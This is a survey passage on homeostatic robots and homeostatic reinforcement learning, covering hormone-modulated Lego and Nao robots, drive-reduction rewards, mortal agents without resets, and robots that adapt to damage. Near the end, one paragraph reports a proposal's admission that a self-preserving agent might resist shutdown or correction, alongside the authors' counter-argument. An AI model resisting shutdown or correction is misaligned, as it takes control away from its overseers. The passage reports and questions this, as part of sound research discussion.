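A later version of the scheme was simple enough to run on a Lego robot. Avila-García and Cañamero (2005), in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, gave the robot two essential variables, temperature and energy. Each is a number with a set-point of 100 and a lethal limit of 0. The drive for each variable is its deficit dᵢ, the distance from the set-point as a fraction between 0 and 1. The robot also measures a cue cᵢ, which is how strongly it detects the matching resource, and combines the two into a motivation:

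mᵢ = dᵢ + (dᵢ × α × cᵢ)

The parameter α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight cues receive. The robot acts on its strongest motivation, consuming the resource that meets that need or searching for it if there is none nearby.

Each behaviour changes the variables by a fixed amount. One step of warming up lowers the temperature deficit by 1 point out of 100 and raises the energy deficit by 0.3 points, while feeding does the reverse. Searching raises both deficits by 0.2 points.

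Suppose the robot's temperature is 50 and its energy is 40, so the deficits are 0.5 and 0.6. It is standing on a heat source that gives a cue of 0.8, and it detects no food. What it does depends on α:

| α | Motivation to warm up | Motivation to feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Leaves to look for food |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Warms up for 6 steps, then leaves |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Warms up for 15 steps, then leaves |

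The robot eventually leaves because warming up reduces one deficit but increases the other. With a higher α, it stays at a resource longer, so it makes fewer trips but lets the other deficit grow more.

In this formula the deficit counts even when the cue is zero, so the formula does not need the minimum cue that Spier had to add to his and McFarland's rule.

### A rival and a predator

The Lego robot operated in an arena one metre square, where bright patches on the floor stood for heat and dark patches for food. It coped well alone, but the scheme began to fail when Avila-García and Cañamero added a second robot with the same needs. Sometimes a robot kept consuming one resource until it died from lack of the other, and sometimes its rival pushed it off a patch before it had finished.

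The remedy was a simulated hormone, a number that rises with the risk of death and when the robot detects its rival. As the hormone rises, α falls, so a robot in danger responds less to whatever is in front of it and more to its larger deficit. If the robot is facing its rival and is not close to death, the hormone also makes it ignore its bumpers, so it pushes instead of backing away.

In 16 runs of about five minutes each, the hormone made the cycle of feeding and warming stable again. When its rival approached, a robot on a patch would stop consuming and drive straight at the other robot. On contact, it pushed if its own variables were safe and turned away otherwise. Avila-García and Cañamero note that an observer could take this behaviour for aggression, fear or the defence of a resource, none of which the program represents.

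They then added a third variable, integrity, which fell whenever a predator robot bumped into a wire ring around the prey. The prey could recover at a nest, but its only sensor suited to detecting the predator pointed forwards and seldom picked it up. A hormone served as a kind of memory. Each sighting released some of the hormone, which increased the integrity deficit that the prey registered. At the maximum hormone level, an undamaged prey behaved as if it had a deficit of 0.5. The hormone decayed by 2 per cent at every step, so without further sightings its level halved about every 34 steps, or nine seconds.

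Over nearly two hours of testing, robots with the hormone spent significantly more time seeking the nest and recovering there. They also interrupted more meals, yet they regulated their internal variables better overall. In a later University of Hertfordshire thesis on Lego robots, O'Bryne found that how well such an architecture performs depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its controller.

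### Does pleasure help?

In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) tested the weighting more thoroughly on Nao, a small humanoid robot. It had to find red balls (food) and green balls (drink) in an arena two metres square. Both deficits, here measured from 0 to 100, grew by 0.4 points a second, and each "bite" removed 10 points. A robot that started with deficits of 20 and found nothing would die after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

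They compared three fixed values of α with a simulated pleasure hormone that raised α whenever a deficit began to improve. Their measure of discomfort was:

D = 100 − √((100 − d₁)(100 − d₂))

Deficits of 20 and 80 give a discomfort of 60, although their average is only 50. The measure reaches 100 as soon as either deficit does, so a robot cannot make up for dying of thirst by being well fed. There were ten runs for each setting, of up to six minutes each, in an easy arena and in one where a box hid some of the balls:

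| α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Deaths, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robots died in the easy arena. In the hard one, the robots with the highest average comfort were not the most likely to survive. A high α kept a robot working on its smaller deficit while the larger one grew towards the limit.

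The hormone did not give the best result on any of these measures, though Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned it, and with ten runs a difference between two deaths and five could easily be chance. But with the hormone, the robot stuck with a resource about as long as a robot with α fixed at 0.35, and was no more easily distracted by other resources than one with α fixed at 0.1. No fixed value produced that combination. The hormone rose only after the robot had started to consume a resource, when that resource was already in front of it.

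In a further experiment, drink was scarce and some robots got extra hormone for either drinking or eating, regardless of the effect on their deficits. Four of ten robots died without the extra hormone, compared with one when drinking was more pleasurable and three when eating was. Average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with the extra hormone for drinking and to 52.2 with it for eating. Extra pleasure that didn't depend on need could therefore still help a robot meet its needs, even when the pleasure came from the plentiful resource.

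### Learning what to put first

In these robots, a person wrote the rule that turns needs into priorities. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) let a simulated agent learn its priorities instead. The agent had drives for hunger, fatigue and curiosity, and it could eat, rest or interact with the objects it came across. Its reward was computed from how much each result reduced its drives, so the value of a result depended on the agent's condition.

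Their formula fits oddly with the fact they use to introduce the idea, that a meal is more pleasant on an empty stomach. The formula divides each improvement by the deficit that remains, so an improvement of 0.1 that leaves an overall deficit of 0.2 is worth four times as much as the same improvement leaving a deficit of 0.8.

The agent learned different priorities in different worlds. In the first world, where every object allowed every behaviour, its choices matched its most urgent drive 72 per cent of the time, up from about 20 per cent at the start. It chose at random in a fifth of cases, so it could not have matched every time. In the second world, where each object allowed only one behaviour, it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed. Getting all three drives back to a comfortable level took 11 behaviours on average in the first world and 26 in the second.

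No explicit rule made the agent choosy in one place and opportunistic in the other. But Cos and colleagues varied only the surroundings, not the formula, so their runs do not show how much of this behaviour a simpler, fixed reward would have produced.

### Balancing several needs at once

The prey robot that headed for its nest before it was damaged was doing something close to allostasis, which means adjusting priorities among several regulated variables as circumstances change. In *Robot regulatory behaviour based on fundamental homeostatic and allostatic principles*, Guerrero Rosado and Verschure (2021) proposed a controller for this based on the medial reticular formation, a brainstem structure that controls general arousal. They planned to test it on a mobile robot that would imitate the sand-diving lizard, a standard example of an animal that regulates itself through its behaviour.

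The results come from a different model, which Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022) describe in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*. A simulated agent needs warmth and water. Each need has its own population of model neurons, which becomes more active as the need departs from its set-point. The two populations inhibit each other, so the more active one suppresses the other and steers the agent towards the resource it needs. Once the agent has satisfied that need, the other population takes over.

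Over each of 50 runs, the warm part of the arena shrank to a strip along one edge, far from the water. The agent followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between the position of the warm region and the agent's average position when seeking warmth. The longer journeys left both needs less well satisfied, but the agent did not start to neglect one in favour of the other.

With mutual inhibition, a population can stay active after the agent has met its need and keep suppressing the other. When Guerrero Rosado and colleagues briefly inhibited both populations after each success, the agent kept its variables nearer their set-points and divided its efforts more evenly. They acknowledge that they had "arbitrarily set" how quickly each need grew because they lacked physiological data.

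### Could a vulnerable body feel?

The needs described so far are numbers in a program. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed building needs into the robot's material instead. They object that intelligence is often defined as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should have an overriding goal of its own, to preserve itself.

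Their proposal draws on Antonio Damasio's theory that feelings are the mental expression of how well life is going in the body. They would combine homeostatic regulation with soft robotics and with software that merges information from several senses. A soft body can stretch, tear or puncture by degrees, and sensors throughout the material could register each change. The robot could then detect how contact with the world affects its body and respond.

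Man and Damasio expect such machines to have equivalents of feeling, to work better across a range of environments, and to give researchers a platform for studying consciousness. They cite parts that engineers had built by 2019: electronic skins that detect and locate damage, soft electronics that heal themselves, and soft actuators that withstand damage. They do not report a complete machine that regulates itself through a body made of such parts.

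Better performance is the easiest of these predictions to test. Researchers could give two robots the same task and let only one use its damage sensors to guide its behaviour. If that robot did better, it would be weak evidence of feeling, because a vulnerable robot might protect itself very well without feeling anything. Man and Damasio also tie feelings to organisms that are already capable of mental states, so even on their account homeostasis alone would not be enough.

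### Interoceptive AI

Two frameworks from 2026 also emphasize internal states but are more cautious about feeling. Both are named after interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. Sungwoo Lee, Choong-Wan Woo, Karl Friston and others published one of them that August, and AlphaGalileo describes it in *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*. Robots already respond to a low battery or a hot motor with preset rules. Lee and colleagues want internal states to continuously shape what an agent learns and attends to, because these states remain available even when the outside world changes beyond recognition.

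EVAAA implements the framework in a three-dimensional virtual world with obstacles, predators, changing temperatures, and day and night. Agents learn to keep four variables (satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage) within range as the world gets harder over four levels. They then face situations absent from training. In one test an agent has to choose between two resources according to its needs, and in another it has to weigh a resource against the risk of injury. This is Cañamero's problem, but here the agent learns how to weigh its needs instead of using a formula. The researchers give the example of a physical robot that learns to spare a damaged part, but this is still a suggestion. They warn against reading internal regulation as a sign of consciousness.

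Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews the field and sets four requirements. An interoceptive agent has to estimate its own internal state, keep it within bounds under disturbance, let its uncertainty affect how it learns and explores, and change its subgoals when its internal state deteriorates. One way to build this in is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

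reward = task reward − λ × (weighted deviations of the internal variables)

Candia-Rivera suggests that this subtraction may prevent success at a task from offsetting a severe internal breakdown, but it does not guarantee that. With λ at 1, a task worth 10 points still outweighs a 9-point penalty for internal damage. To put survival first, the designer would have to let the penalty grow without limit near the lethal boundary or add a rule that overrides the task. Either way, a person decides how much the machine's condition affects its behaviour.

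### Whose needs are they?

The main objection to all these designs is that a designer chooses which variables count, what their set-points are, how fast they drift and what restores them. If a need is the robot's own only when the robot's organisation makes some state bad for it, these needs belong to the designer. Candia-Rivera makes much the same point about embodied AI, whose objectives are "externally imposed by design".

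The Nao robot's hydration, for example, was only a number, since its body contained no water. If Lewis and Cañamero had moved the set-point halfway down the scale, the robot would have worked to keep its hydration at that level, without harm. It also had real needs that its program left out. Its battery ran down and its joints heated up, so the experimenters paused for at least ten minutes between runs to recharge it and let the motors cool.

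The robots do some things nobody planned. Driving at a rival and hurrying back to a nest were both by-products of simpler rules. This is compatible with the objection, because both behaviours are ways of pursuing an end that came from the table of variables.

A defender can answer that we did not choose our needs either. Natural selection set how much glucose our blood should contain, and we still count hunger as our own. This defeats the simplest form of the objection, because a need can come from elsewhere and still belong to the creature that has it. But it does not show that the Nao's needs were its own. Selection could not have put the lower limit for blood glucose just anywhere, because tissues starve below a certain level whatever the animal's brain registers, whereas the Nao's limits corresponded to nothing in the Nao. The better objection is therefore about what the variable is connected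 to, more than who chose it.

Researchers have made some progress toward robots that learn or evolve their needs. In *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, Gershenson and González used reinforcement learning to adjust the parameter that weighs internal against external stimuli, as α does in Cañamero's scheme. Cos and colleagues describe experiments from 2005 in which Damoulas and others evolved the values that agents place on bodily effects, and only a small fraction of the agents were stable enough to contribute to the next generation. Learning a weight changes how an agent pursues its needs, but not the needs themselves. Evolving the values changes more, but in a simulation the programmer still writes the rule that determines which agents count as stable. An evolved set-point would be as arbitrary as one chosen by the programmer if nothing in the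 agent depended on it.

The most promising reply is that what matters is whether failure ends the system, not where its needs came from. The Nao does not meet this standard, because its "death" ended a trial but left the robot intact. The Johns Hopkins Beast does better, since it stopped working when its battery was flat. But the system must also regulate the variable it depends on. A light bulb stops working for good when its filament breaks, but we do not say that it needed to stay cool, because it does not regulate its temperature.

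Not every motive has to pass this test. People are curious, and they like food that doesn't nourish them, and unsatisfied curiosity is rarely fatal. Cos and colleagues likewise gave their agent a restlessness variable with no lethal limit. A life-based theorist can accept such motives in a creature that also has needs it must meet to survive, but none of the creatures in these experiments had such needs.

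Engineers could narrow the gap by making battery charge and motor temperature the essential variables in Cañamero's scheme. They would still choose the limits, but not freely, because a robot whose temperature limit was too high would burn out its motors. A flat battery is less serious because anyone with a charger can recharge it. Whether such a robot has anything at stake depends on whether its processes are precarious in the enactivists' sense.

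## Can an agent learn by keeping its internal state in range?

The simulated agent of Cos and colleagues used rewards based on its drives to learn which need to put first. The general method, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for picking actions, to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and about 3.5 after ten.

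The designer of a learning agent normally decides what counts as a reward, such as points in a game, but nobody does this for an animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set-points. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives.

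### Reward as a fall in drive

Let hᵢ be the present value of a regulated variable, such as blood glucose or body temperature, and hᵢ* its set-point. The drive D combines all the deviations into one number, and the reward r is the amount by which D falls:

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after)

The parameters n and m control how the drive grows as the body gets further from its set-points. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*). Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1, so that the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal.

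Suppose there is one variable, with n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square of the deficit. Three units of food reduce a deficit of 5 to 2, so the drive falls from 25 to 4 and the reward is 21. The same three units reduce a deficit of 3 to zero, and the drive falls only from 9 to 0, a reward of 9. Other amounts of food give these rewards:

| Food eaten | Reward at a deficit of 5 | Reward at a deficit of 3 |
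|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9 | 5 |
| 3 units | 21 | 9 |
| 5 units | 25 | 5 |
| 7 units | 21 | −7 |

A larger meal gives the agent more reward only until it brings the agent to its set-point. Beyond that, the reward shrinks, and a large enough meal becomes a punishment. Older models that multiply hunger by the amount of food have no such peak, so an experiment could distinguish them from this one.

The formula also makes the agent cautious. At a deficit of 5, a guaranteed two units of food gives a reward of 16, while an even chance of four units or nothing gives an average reward of 12.

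A second need lowers the reward for eating. If the agent with a food deficit of 3 also has a water deficit of 4, its drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4. Three units of food reduce the drive to 16, so the reward is about 2.4, compared with 9 without the water deficit. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

### Why discounting matters

Defined in this way, the pursuit of reward and the regulation of the body turn out to be the same problem. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. For any path that ends at the set-point, the discounted rewards add up as follows:

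(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so any path that maximizes the total reward on the left also minimizes the last bracket, the discounted sum of deviations.

If γ is 1, the last term vanishes and every path is worth the same. Suppose two agents both start with a deficit of 5. One eats three units and then two, so its drive goes from 25 to 4 to 0. The other lets its deficit grow to 7 and then eats seven units at once, so its drive goes from 25 to 49 to 0. Without discounting, both earn 25, because the second agent loses 24 and then gains 49. With γ at 0.9, the first earns 24.6 and the second 20.1. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount the future to stay stable.

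The proof compares only paths that end at the set-point, and it assumes that the agent's estimate of how an outcome will affect its body is right on average. It also concerns the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may never find.

The optimal policy may not be the safest one. With γ at 0.9, a deviation a hundred steps ahead has less than 0.003 per cent of the weight of one now, so the optimal policy could still lead the agent to a disaster that far ahead. The algebra is also the same for any variable, whether it stands for the glucose in an animal's blood or the "hydration" of the Nao robot.

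### Rats, alcohol and water

Keramati and Gutkin tested the theory by simulating published animal experiments. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up before the injection.

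Simple drive reduction cannot explain why a rat warms itself before it is cold, because doing so moves its temperature away from the set-point. The simulated agent learned to do the same because a small early deviation prevented a larger one later.

McFarland, the ethologist who later worked with Steels on robots, ran the other experiment. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow one delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that got the water by mouth switched to the yellow key and pecked it until their thirst subsided. Those that got it through the tube never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well.

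Animals don't learn to seek water delivered straight to the stomach, which seems to refute the theory because that water reduces the drive. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by having the agent estimate from taste how much an outcome will help. The agent estimates zero for water it can't taste, so it never learns to seek that water. How much the animals drank before stopping depended on the total water they had received, by mouth or stomach. The model reproduces this too, because satiety depends on the actual state of the body.

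Overeating is harder to fit into this account. One objection in the peer reviews published by eLife is that obesity and drug-taking plainly violate homeostasis. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin respond by adding a bonus T to the reward that does not depend on need. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set-point and each portion contains K units of nutrition, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set-point by T/(2K). With a bonus of 8 and two units per portion, the agent would settle two units above its original set-point.

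That may describe binge eating well, but a theory that can add reward unrelated to need is difficult to refute with examples of needless eating. Its new predictions are better tests. If an animal has been getting 1 gram for each lever press and the dose drops to 0.125 grams, the theory predicts a brief burst of pressing before the rate settles, while classical feedback models predict an immediate change to a higher steady rate. Later work has also compared the theory with brain recordings. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applied it to dopamine responses that depend on both an animal's need for sodium and the taste of sodium.

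### From random search to learned survival

The roboticist Naoto Yoshida has used these ideas to build successors to Ashby's homeostat. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (2018), Yoshida argued that the original could not scale up because it searched for its settings at random, and redefined the homeostat's goal as maximising the probability of surviving many steps in a row.

Small risks matter a great deal on this definition. An agent with a 0.99 probability of surviving each step has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred steps, while at 0.999 the chance is 90 per cent. The probability of surviving a whole sequence is a product, and taking its logarithm gives a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximise. Yoshida derived a reward from this goal and gave it to simulated agents, some of which had to rely on visual input. They learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep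 their essential variables stable without separate rewards for each. They chose from a short list of discrete actions, so they did not have to learn how to move a body.

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) described a "neural homeostat", a neural network that controls a simulated body through continuous motor commands. It learned by deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a many-layered network, and its only rewards came from the state of its own body. They compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies and found that rewarding a fall in drive worked best.

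This agent received no reward for walking itself, but it had to move to reach food. A 2024 paper by the same group, *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, extended the method to agents that combine images with other senses. Yoshida and colleagues cite it for the finding that whole-body movement appears as a side effect of controlling internal states. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives a simulated four-legged body with eight joints a metabolism to regulate.

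Homeostasis accounts for only part of the behavior here. Besides the short reward formula, the designers supply a body that can walk, a world with food in it, and a rule for how food affects the body. Homeostasis then determines when walking is worth the effort.

All this took place in simulation. KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, describes the basic work on deep homeostatic learning as a series of simulation studies. Yoshida and colleagues cite a separate 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, as evidence that the approach also works on hardware.

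The social robot Mini is another physical example. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes how its controller was trained in simulation and then transferred to the robot. Mini's deficits, which include hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue, all started at 50 out of 100. Over 300 time steps, Mini kept its overall well-being at about 90. It could not reach 100 because it could attend to only one need at a time while the others grew. The controller ran on a real machine, but the hunger of a robot like Mini exists only in its software.

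### A body that runs down

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, an agent's internal state changed only when the agent acted or the experiment disturbed it. An agent at its set-point could stay there by doing nothing, like the homeostat with its needles at rest, which made its task unnaturally easy. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a continuous-time model in which the internal state drifts whenever the agent does not act.

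They proved the link between reward and stability again for this case. If V is the total discounted reward from now on, J the total discounted drive and d the present drive, then:

V = d + ln(γ) · J

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so maximising V still means minimising J. This version requires only that the agent's internal variables stay within some bounds, not that they end at the set-point. That suits an organism better, since animals need to keep eating throughout their lives.

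The simulated agent moves around a closed two-dimensional space with unlimited resources at fixed places. It can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Muscular fatigue builds up as it moves, making it unable first to run and then to walk. If it goes too long without sleep, it can only sleep.

The agent has a measure of how uncomfortable each internal state is, but it has to learn how its body and the world respond to its actions. One neural network learns to predict the next state, and another estimates J, the future discomfort. The agent usually picks the action with the lowest expected discomfort, and sometimes acts at random to explore.

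After training, the second network predicted less future discomfort near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. Laurencon and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept. They did not compare the agent with one that learned in another way, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not that it works better than alternatives.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) present a later version in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. They object that the earlier theory treated homeostasis as an episode with an end, when for an animal it is a continuous task. Their agent, also simulated, has two resources with set-points of 1 and 2. It starts with very little of either and learns to keep both in balance.

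An agent whose body runs down can also have reason to plan. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control (2025)* describes simulated foragers whose internal variables decay and whose movements are penalized. When resources are sparse, the best policy includes stocking up in advance.

### When the food moves

In most of these worlds, the food stays where the agent has learned to find it. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) asked whether an agent could learn to keep searching when the food moves. Meta-learning is the capacity to adapt to new conditions without further changes to the network's weights.

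The simulated agent has no limbs, only an energy level x with a set-point of 0. At each step it either rests or pulls one of three levers. One lever hides food and delivers it nine times out of ten, and there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that the food moves to another lever. Energy changes like this:

x(next) = x − 0.05 + 0.12 × (1 if it eats, otherwise 0)

The agent dies if x reaches 1 or −1. Starting from the set-point, it starves after about 20 steps without food and dies of excess after about 15 steps of constant eating. It has to eat on about 42 per cent of steps to hold its energy steady. Pulling levers at random would feed it on only 30 per cent, so it could not survive that way for long.

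Yoshida trained a network with a built-in memory using proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm. In the main design, the network received the agent's most recent action and either its current energy level or its last four energy levels. For comparison, one network received only the current energy level, and another also received the last action and the last reward.

| Information the network received | Survival, out of at most 2,000 steps |
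|---|---|
| Energy only | Failed to survive for long |
| Energy and last action | Much better, especially with four energy readings |
| Energy, last action and last reward | Quickly reached the maximum |

The first network's failure makes sense because it could detect a rise in energy but not which lever had caused it. It survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. Adding the last action to the input let the network match levers to changes in energy, and including several readings made those changes easier to detect. Its weights stayed fixed during the tests, so it must have used its memory to follow the food.

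Homeostatic reward was therefore not sufficient for this kind of flexibility. All the networks learned from the same reward but differed in the information they received.

### Death as a reset

When one of Yoshida's agents "dies", the program resets the agent and the environment but keeps the network's weights and continues training. An animal can't learn from its own death, but here the learning algorithm uses the steps that led to the death to improve the policy, which the next agent then uses.

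A defender can reasonably explain where the agent's caution comes from by comparing the network to a lineage instead of an individual. Each episode is then a life, and training plays the role of evolution, which also took many deaths to produce animals that avoid dying. But Yoshida's network keeps everything it has learned when the agent dies, whereas an animal loses it. If an agent dies during a test after training, the only consequence is a shorter recorded survival time.

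With the right reward, death still counts as a loss in the agent's calculations, despite the reset. Suppose the agent's total reward stops accumulating at death, as in ordinary training, and the drive is x². An agent halfway to its limit has a drive of 0.25, and one at the limit has a drive of 1. But if the reward at each step were simply minus the drive, then with γ at 0.9 the agent would total −2.5 by staying halfway for ever and −1 by dying at the next step, so it would do better to die.

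When the reward is the fall in drive, staying halfway earns 0 and dying earns −0.75. Dying earns the same as staying at the fatal level forever, because a constant drive earns nothing further. This may partly explain why the fall in drive did best in the 2021 comparison. These agents are not indifferent to death, since their policies are shaped to avoid it. The objection is instead that death's only consequence for them is a bad score.

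Keramati and Gutkin described a different way for an agent to learn to avoid death without dying. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set-point and could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. It moved at random at first, but a long run of steps in one direction is unlikely by chance, and each step away from the set-point brought a punishment that made the same step less likely next time. In a million trials, the agent never went beyond 40 units. Among 100,000 such agents, each run for 1,500 trials, the furthest reached 61.

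They suggest that animals could learn this way to avoid dangerous states they have never experienced. However, the method relies on an environment where each step is small and reversible, and nothing changes while the agent hesitates. Yoshida's lever-pulling agent, by contrast, loses energy at every step and has about 20 steps to find food.

### Agents with no way back

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) object that in most simulations a terminal state is just the transition to the next episode. They propose removing this reset. In a mortal agent, as they define it, no action makes a difference in a terminal state, and no outside reset rescues the agent from it. Their team includes Antonio Damasio, who had earlier proposed building feeling machines from soft, vulnerable materials.

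Christov-Moore and colleagues also want the agent's machinery to be part of the world it acts in. In an ordinary simulation, the sensors, motors and policy work equally well however badly the agent is doing. Yoshida's lever-puller, for example, is as capable one step from starvation as at its set-point. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest making a sensor less precise as energy falls, weakening motors through wear, or letting damage alter the policy, so that neglecting one need would make the next harder to meet.

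In some homeostatic agents, the state of the body already affects, to a small degree, the agent's ability to look after it. In the 2021 model by Laurencon and colleagues, a tired agent loses the ability to run and then to walk. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, define a vulnerable body by this same circular relation.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to keep as many future options open as they can, a goal they formalise as empowerment. They think this would lead the agents to build models of the world that transfer to new situations, and eventually to care for others whose survival affects their own. These are predictions, since the paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments of its own. Horibe and Yoshida (2024) make a related argument for homeostasis as an open-ended goal in a discussion paper, *Emergence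 of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*.

The evidence they cite on care only partly supports their argument. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, two agents each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents did not help when they could only observe their partner's condition. They helped only when the researchers included the partner's deviations from homeostasis in the agent's own drive. Shared vulnerability was not enough to produce care, which came from a term the researchers had added to the reward.

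Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent built to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. Without experiments, it is hard to tell which effect would be stronger.

Permanent death also makes training difficult in practice, because an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Engineers could train the agent with resets and remove them afterwards, but its caution would then come from the method they object to. Or they could train a large population and copy the survivors, in which case much of the learning would happen across generations.

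It is also unclear what would make a software agent's death permanent, since someone can usually restore a saved copy. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that a state is terminal if the agent cannot recover from it by itself, even if outsiders could repair it. But Yoshida's lever-pulling agent cannot revive itself either, and the surrounding program always restarts it. By this standard, ordinary agents are closer to mortal than the proposal implies.

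Deleting the network when its energy ran out would make death final, but only because a programmer had tied deletion to an energy variable. The suggestion that an agent's sensors and motors should deteriorate as it neglects its needs is more promising and easier to test. Researchers could train two agents that differ only in whether neglect damages their sensors and motors, then compare how well they perform in an unfamiliar environment.

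## Can machines repair and rebuild their own bodies?

An agent whose sensors and motors wear out has a reason to maintain them, but it also needs a way to do so. Animals deal with damage in several ways. A dog with an injured leg walks on the other three, and its skin closes over a cut. A hermit crab moves into an empty shell, and a lizard that has lost its tail grows another. Engineers have built machines that do something like each of these. Some compensate for damage by moving differently, some heal a material, some replace a part, and at least one makes a part. People often call all of this self-repair, although a robot that only changes how it moves is still damaged.

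### Limping with a model of the body

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two tilt sensors. The robot first made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies, or self-models, that would have tilted similarly.

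Many different models of the robot's body can explain the result of one movement. The program therefore looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and the robot performed that one next. Suppose one model has a full-length right leg and another has a right leg half as long. If the robot lifts its left leg, both models might predict the same tilt, so the result would not help choose between them. If it pushes down with its right leg, one model might predict a tilt of 15 degrees and the other 5, and the tilt sensors would show which was closer.

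After 16 of these rounds, the program used the most accurate model to plan a gait, testing ways of walking in simulation before the robot attempted any. Then the researchers removed the lower part of a leg. The program started again from its best earlier model, revised it to reflect the shorter leg, and planned a different gait.

The program inferred the robot's body more accurately when it chose movements by disagreement. In 30 attempts with the intact robot, it inferred the correct layout 13 times. Two versions that chose movements at random did so 7 and 8 times, with the same number of movements and about as much computing. After damage shortened one leg to 9.7 centimetres, the disagreement method misjudged the leg's length by 2.2 centimetres on average, and the random versions by 4.6 and 5.6.

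Even so, the full method found the right layout in fewer than half of its attempts. After damage it could change only the lengths of the limbs, so it could represent a broken leg but not a limb reattached somewhere else.

### Searching a map of gaits

A robot can also compensate for damage without diagnosing it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large set of gaits to try after it was damaged.

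Six numbers described each gait, each giving the share of time one leg spent on the ground. Each number could take five values, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, possible kinds of gait. Before the robot walked, a program simulated millions of gaits and kept the fastest it found of each kind. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits.

When the robot is damaged, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed with a depth camera. If the gait is slow, the program lowers its speed estimates for that gait and similar ones. For example, if a gait fails because it relies heavily on a missing leg, the program also lowers its estimates for other gaits that use that leg. It then picks another gait, favouring both high predicted speed and parts of the map where its predictions are uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicts.

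Each failure therefore helps to guide the next choice, unlike in the random search of Ashby's homeostat. Cully and colleagues' robot needed a median of 8 trials, or 66 seconds, to recover from four kinds of damage. The median speeds, in metres per second, were:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
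| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
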